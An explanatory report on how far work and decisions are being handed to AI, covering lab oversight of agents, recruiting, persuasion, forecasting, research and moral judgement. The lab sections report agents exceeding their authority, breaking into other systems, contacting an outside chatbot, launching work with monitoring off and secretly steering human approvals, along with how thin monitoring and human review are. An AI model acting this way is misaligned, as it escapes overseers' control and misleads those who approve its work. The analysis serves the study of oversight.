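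The companies have a strong incentive to hand over more actions. Anthropic reports that Claude spends around 80 per cent of the time in its working sessions waiting for a person. Removing those waits would shorten such a session by about 80 per cent, whereas doubling the model's speed would shorten it by only 10 per cent.

### Reviewing 50 transcripts out of 100,000

Other AI systems do most of the reviewing. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week as possibly harmful, and people read about 50. Pistillo and colleagues combine these figures, from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, with another Anthropic publication that puts the share flagged at one or two in every thousand:

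- 100,000 flags at one or two per thousand means 50 to 100 million transcripts a week.
- People read 50 of the 100,000 flagged transcripts, or 1 in 2,000.
- They therefore read between one in a million and one in two million of all transcripts.

These numbers cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. OpenAI's figures imply that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 of its internal coding sessions went to a person for review.

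At ten minutes per transcript, reading every one would take more than 200,000 full-time staff. Reading only the flagged ones would take about 420. A large AI company could afford that many, but probably wouldn't consider it worthwhile if most flags were false alarms.

Reviewing only a small share of agents' actions isn't necessarily a problem. Banks don't read every card payment, and their customers soon report the frauds they missed. But an AI laboratory may have nobody to report what it misses. If an agent quietly weakens a safety test, the first sign may be that a model passes when it should have failed.

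AI systems filter and summarise the flags first, so the 50 transcripts are not a random sample. If 100 of the 100,000 flags were serious, a random 50 would include at least one of them only about 5 per cent of the time. Good filtering can raise that chance greatly, but the result then depends on the filter. An AI monitor may share the blind spots of the agent it watches. Some OpenAI agents have also launched work with monitoring switched off.

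Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing AI monitors and human reviewers together by planting flaws in the agents' work. American airport security tests its screeners in a similar way, by adding images of fictitious weapons to their X-ray displays. Apollo has run tests of this kind on AI monitors, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a comparable test of its human reviewers. Until one does, we can tell that people read only a small share of the transcripts, but not how many flaws they miss.

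### Who authorises the next step

Apollo's report is inconsistent about who makes the most important decisions. In the summary, Pistillo and his co-authors write that high-level decisions, including safety assessments and deployment decisions, are "increasingly handed off to AI agents". In the body, they write that "consequential go/no-go decisions still remain under human control", and that chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees make them.

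The body is better supported than the summary, which bases its claim on the 26 per cent of research that Claude leads, even though people still approve the results of that work. An agent that plans and runs an experiment takes over many smaller choices but does not gain the power to release a model. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful job left to a person was setting the direction.

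Human approval can still become a formality. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which, 86 per cent of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. They don't report how often people would have chosen it anyway, so the figure doesn't measure the agents' influence. But the result is a reason to test executives as well as reviewers with some deliberately flawed proposals.

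The companies haven't made clear which decisions they will always keep for people. Anthropic has said that it may require human approval for "certain decisions" as agents take on more research, but it hasn't yet named those decisions.

### When agents exceeded their authority

In 2026 AI agents repeatedly went beyond what their developers had allowed. Pistillo and colleagues cite incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in which agents broke into other companies' systems or interfered with government websites. All the incidents began with agents the companies were using or testing internally, before or apart from any release to customers.

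In one OpenAI incident, an agent found a way to contact an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 900 actions in that time. A monitor that can only raise an alarm is therefore weak protection against irreversible actions, so the software has to block those before they happen.

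Many alarms at once would be even harder to handle. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reading 50 a week, they would need almost two years to finish. A company would assign more staff, but the new reviewers would have to understand the agents' work quickly enough to be useful.

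## Which human competencies may be handed over next

AI agents now do most of the research work inside the companies that build them, but people there still decide which models to release. Recruitment, fundraising and forecasting have similar gaps between doing the work and making the decision. For example, an experiment can show that a system interviews job applicants well, but how much authority the system gets depends on what employers, courts and customers will allow.

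### Questioning people

PSG Global Solutions recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested what happened when an AI voice agent conducted the firm's job interviews. The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), 67,056 of these were eligible, and the researchers randomly assigned each applicant a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. The main results compare applicants assigned a human with those assigned an AI, who together account for 53,660 applications.

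The agent told applicants it was an AI. It followed the recruiters' interview guide and chose follow-up questions based on the applicants' answers. Applicants then took a language test and an analytical test. A human recruiter reviewed the interview and the scores and decided whether to offer a job.

| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who got an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
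| Median time from interview to decision | 2.6 days | 6.7 days |
| Median time from application to first day at work | 19 days | 22 days |
| Survey respondents who reported gender discrimination | 5.98% | 3.30% |

(The times cover people who applied online and went on to start work.)

Applicants with the AI interviewer were 12 per cent more likely to get an offer (about ten extra offers per 1,000 applicants), 18 per cent more likely to start work and 17 per cent more likely to stay at least 30 days. The firm's recruiters had predicted the opposite.

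Recruiters might have made more offers because they had become less choosy. In that case the extra staff should have left sooner, but among people who accepted an offer, those whom the AI had interviewed were 6 per cent more likely to be in the job a month later. In a version revised in September 2026, Jabarian and Henkel also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired. (Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended, which he disclosed.)

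The AI interviewer also had drawbacks. About 5 per cent of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and technical faults affected 7 per cent. Recruiters took longer to reach a decision, which more than cancelled out the time saved in scheduling. When applicants had a choice, 78 per cent picked the AI, but they had somewhat lower test scores than those who picked a person. It is also uncertain whether the AI saves money. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that, at Philippine wages, a human interview costs about $2.48 and an AI one between $1.30 and $3.03, plus $10,000 to set up the system. The system would pay for itself after 8,475 interviews at the lowest AI price, but never at the highest.

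The recruiters still decided whom to hire, but when the AI had done the interview, they gave the interview score less weight and the language test more. A one-standard-deviation increase in the interview score raised the chance of an offer by about 7 percentage points, compared with 10 when the recruiters had done the interview themselves. In an interview with Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?* (2025), Jabarian confirmed that applicants with the AI interviewer never spoke to a person. The AI therefore decided which answers to pursue, and this determined what evidence the recruiters had. These were entry-level jobs that consist largely of talking to strangers on the phone, so interviews for surgeons or head teachers might go differently.

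### Persuading people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the University of Oxford. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

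| Human persuaders | AI's advantage, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional charity canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters, after eight hours of coaching | 4.1 |
| The same coached debaters, against an AI slowed to human speed | 0.0 |

The last row suggests that the AI's advantage comes from the speed and length of its replies. The unrestricted AI replied almost instantly with messages of about 294 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. The AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 when the researchers limited its speed and message length. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants were poor at telling them apart.

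In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6p, and the AI increased it by 21.3p, about three times as much. The ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The participants were paid to have the conversation, whereas most people can ignore a political message. People may still have the advantage on the telephone. Jabarian and Henkel cite an experiment in which AI callers were less effective than people at collecting debts.

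A persuader usually has no authority to lose to an AI, because the charity or party chooses the cause and the listener decides whether to give or vote. But an AI that persuades well can weaken other people's authority. If a loan officer or a laboratory's safety committee must approve an AI's proposals, and the AI argues better than they do, their approval becomes a weaker check. Requiring short proposals with sources would remove part of the AI's advantage, which seems to depend on the number of claims it makes.

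### Forecasting events

The website Metaculus runs competitions in which people and software estimate the chances of future events, such as a state restricting new data centres. In February, Metaculus (2026) reported that people were still ahead. It projected that AI could overtake the site's community of users by April 2026 and its selected professionals by mid-2027.

According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won a website's seasonal forecasting cup on 5 September, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. One man in Texas built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

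A cup ranking can mislead because it rewards forecasters who answer many questions and keep their answers up to date. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a bot that came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring cup, in the top 3 per cent, but was below average compared with the 54 people who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. The people who enter are also not necessarily the best forecasters in the world. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that professionals still beat the bots in the tournament that ran from January to April.

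Firmer support came in July from a broader test, in which the Forecasting Research Institute found AI statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on a large, regularly updated set of questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, concludes from this that AI has probably reached parity, and treats the cup results as more like exhibition matches. Parity is a fair reading for questions that resolve within months, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to be tested over several years.

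Decision-makers often need conditional forecasts, which are harder. A mayor, for example, wants to know whether crime will fall if she hires 100 more police officers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI did significantly worse on such questions about a year earlier, and experts think it is still behind the best people. Even a good answer might only reflect a correlation, because cities that hire more police may differ in other ways from those that don't.

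Customers have started to use these forecasts anyway. *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that the British company Mantic has clients who consult its AI when they trade, supplies a large American company with scenarios for new regulation, and has worked for the British government. In each case the client still decides what to do. But a report from top human forecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. At that price, an organisation can request forecasts for thousands of small decisions, and is unlikely to have someone review each one before acting on it.

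### Choosing and judging research questions

A researcher has to decide which question is worth asking, what evidence would answer it and when to give up on an idea. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could do this, using two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, received each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further computing power and web access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would any submission.

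The agents did all the programming and ran the experiments without help. Both papers received clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents proposed sensible directions, close to those the authors had taken, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

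Software that reviewed the agents' drafts raised many of the objections that the authors later made, and it never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study, which suggests that they were better at finding faults than at deciding what to do about them.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and already had their own answers in mind. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software and saw nearly all the same failures. Stronger models have appeared since and may do better, especially on questions whose answers a computer can check. Agents already beat experts on some engineering tasks with a fixed score, and language models have solved open problems in mathematics. Training a system to recognise a worthwhile question is much harder, because it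 may take years to find out whether a question was worthwhile, and people disagree about it.

The division of authority in the AI laboratories, where people still set the direction of research, roughly fits these results.

### Moral judgement and weighing outcomes

The bank in the earlier examples needed somebody to say how bad a default was compared with a repaid loan. People can readily get language models to answer such questions, and they often like the answers. In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from *The Ethicist*, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah.

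Such ratings measure approval. If readers in 1850 had rated advice on slavery, the answer they liked best could have been badly wrong. Raters may also reward good prose, and in the persuasion experiments, people were poor at noticing false claims in a fluent argument. Later events show whether a forecast was right, but they can't settle whether a hospital was right to treat the younger patient first.

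Consistency is easier to test. If a model answers "no" when someone asks whether to report a colleague, and also "no" when they ask whether to keep quiet, at least one answer is wrong, and a tester can tell this without knowing which. Consistent answers can still be wrong, however. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder tested models this way in a 2025 study. Most of the models were biased towards answering "no" in moral dilemmas, so their advice, unlike people's, changed with the wording of the question. Their answers also favoured inaction more strongly than those of a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent.

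Another approach is to let people supply the weights and have software apply them. Rachel Freedman and colleagues showed participants pairs of imaginary patients and asked which should receive a kidney. They estimated from the answers how much weight participants gave to age, drinking and general health, and used those weights to break ties in a simulated kidney exchange. This method makes the weights visible, so others can object to them. Someone must still decide whom to ask, which facts about the patients to include, and whether a majority's dislike of drinkers should count at all.

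No major institution appears to have formally given an AI the right to set such weights. AI may gain some of that power informally, for instance when an AI office agent books a cheaper hotel further from the station and nobody asks why.

### How reliability changes the answer

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. The tasks come mostly from software and related fields. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it estimated that the model succeeded half the time on tasks that took a person 4 hours and 49 minutes, and 80 per cent of the time on tasks that took 27 minutes.

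METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall by a constant factor whenever the task doubles in length:

odds of success = (h / t)^β

Here t is the task's length, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls. The two figures for Opus 4.5 imply a β of about 0.58. On that curve, a 95 per cent success rate would correspond to tasks of about two minutes. This extrapolates well beyond what METR set out to measure, so the only dependable conclusion is that higher success rates correspond to shorter tasks.

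The success rate a system needs depends on how much harm a failure does. By the rule used earlier for algorithms, 80 per cent is enough if a failure does less than four times as much harm as a success does good. If it does 19 times as much, the system needs 95 per cent. A programmer who can test code in seconds may accept a model that fails half the time, because each failure wastes only those seconds and a little money. Someone who asks an agent to file a tax return can't check the result so easily.

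The length of tasks that AI models can complete at a 50 or 80 per cent success rate has grown quickly. In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview's 50 per cent length was at least 16 hours, and warned that it couldn't reliably measure anything longer with its tasks. If the ratio between the two lengths were the same as for Opus 4.5, the model's 80 per cent length would be at least an hour and a half. The same month, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the 80 per cent length was doubling about every four months.

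### What people want to keep

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all). The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person judged one from each area.

| Area | Average | Wanted AI to do none of it | Wanted AI to do all of it |
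|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |

Across all nine areas, 15 per cent of answers favoured handing over the entire task and 16 per cent favoured handing over none of it. People who trusted the AI more wanted it to do much more, while those who worried that life would become less fulfilling wanted it to do slightly less. Privacy worries made no clear difference once Wheeler and colleagues allowed for the other factors, although people were most worried about privacy in finance and mental health.

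Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps control of the important decisions. They have little evidence that people want to keep that control. When respondents described in their own words what they wanted, only 8.8 per cent of the answers included an explicit request to review, approve or overrule the AI's work. Other respondents may have taken this for granted, since not all of them were asked about it directly.

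Workers gave similar answers about their jobs. In 2025 Yijia Shao and colleagues published an audit of 844 tasks in 104 American occupations. According to Wheeler and colleagues' summary, workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human control than experts thought technically necessary. Experts who consider only whether software can do a task may overlook why workers value it, but workers may also want more control to protect their jobs.

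People's answers about hypothetical software do not reliably predict what they will do. Most of Wheeler's respondents already liked AI and used it often. One said they would pay $200,000 for a single use, which suggests that some respondents did not consider the price carefully. The Philippine applicants faced a real choice, and nearly four in five chose the AI interviewer, probably in part because it was available immediately. Convenience can lead people to choose AI even if they generally prefer dealing with a person, and a bad experience can make them less willing to use it.

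### Skills lost after delegation

People who hand over a task may also lose the ability to do it themselves. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied this at four Polish centres where doctors examine the bowel with a camera. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen, but doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers looked only at those examinations and counted how often the doctor found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

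In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before AI software was introduced at their clinics. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. The confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors were experienced, so beginners failing to learn can't explain the fall.

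Tiredness or a different mix of patients could account for some of the fall, because the study did not randomise the doctors and the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. A trial that withdrew the software from randomly chosen doctors for a month would show more clearly how much of the fall the software caused.

Airline pilots have long flown with automation. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 of them to fly a simulator with progressively less of it. The pilots could still control the aircraft physically, for the most part, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were and working out what to do next. If the same is true of other jobs, practising the visible tasks will not preserve the thinking skills behind them.

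Relying on software can also keep learners from acquiring a skill. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish secondary school pupils a chatbot for mathematics practice. Compared with pupils who had no chatbot, those with an ordinary one did 48 per cent better in practice but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. Employers can likewise ask trainees to commit to an answer before they see the software's.

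### When the last human step disappears

A company may have a person review its software's decisions for years, then suddenly drop the review after only a modest improvement in the software. Suppose a recruiter's review costs an employer $2 per applicant and improves one hiring decision in 100 by an average of $300. The review is worth $3 per applicant, so the employer keeps it. If better software halves the number of decisions the recruiter improves, the review is worth only $1.50 per applicant, and the employer can save money by removing the recruiter from these decisions entirely.

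Competition makes such steps harder to keep. Customer service applicants often apply to several employers at once, so an employer that takes a week to review an interview will lose some of them to faster rivals. A charity whose competitors raise three times as much per conversation would face similar pressure. An employer can also stop reviewing interviews for a bad reason, such as never having measured what the reviews achieve.

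Liability can give employers a reason to keep human review. If the recruiter's signature also saves the employer an average of $1 per applicant in legal costs, the review is worth $2.50 in total and the employer keeps it, though the recruiter may sign without much scrutiny. The law can also require human involvement even when it costs more than it is worth, as European rules on automated decisions partly do, or remove legal barriers to automation, as Utah did for its prescription pilot.

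Handovers are slower, with good reason, where feedback is scarce. A call centre can tell within a month whether a recruit has stayed, but a university can't tell that soon whether an AI agent chose the right research programme. Organisations that hand over such decisions early will rely on reputation or on tests of easier tasks.

Finally, some tasks are worth doing even if software would do them better. Someone may want to write to a grieving friend herself because the effort is part of what she is giving. In Wheeler's survey, the fear of a less fulfilling life had only a small effect on how much people wanted to delegate, so the wish to do things oneself may protect particular activities more than whole occupations. It also does little to protect paid work, because an employer can save money by delegating a task without losing the satisfaction the worker got from it.

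### Fast and slow forecasts

Predictions about how soon AI will match people differ by decades, partly because they concern different events. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects rapid progress in AI research. OpenAI's date for an automated researcher is a target rather than an estimate. Metaculus users predict when a single system will pass certain tests. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records.

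| Who | What would have to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, May 2026 | An AI builds its own successor with no human involvement | About 30% likely by 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher exists | Target of March 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | One system passes a set of language, mathematics and video-game tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | One system passes a harder set, including a long conversation test and assembling a model car | October 2032 |
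| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| The institute's best forecasters, spring 2026 | The same | Median of 2047, on the same condition |

Under the institute's demanding standard, a single occupation in which AI lagged would delay the date, so the respondents could expect AI to take over most desk work well before 2047. Based on recent test results, the institute has also suggested that its typical expert is underestimating progress. Clark and OpenAI work with the newest systems before outsiders see them, but they also have a commercial interest in people believing that those systems will soon be very powerful. An automated researcher would have to overcome the failures that Kirgis and colleagues found, such as not knowing when to start again.

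Some researchers doubt that current methods will reach human-level intelligence. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that language models will not lead to it. His objection is a weaker reason to rule out handing over single tasks, since the interviewing agent in the Philippines collected better answers than recruiters did without anything like general intelligence.

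Only Clark's forecast involves a transfer of authority by definition, because an AI could build its successor without human involvement only if a company let it. The others are about what systems will be able to do. Even if they all came true, a hospital or a court could still require a person to make the decision.
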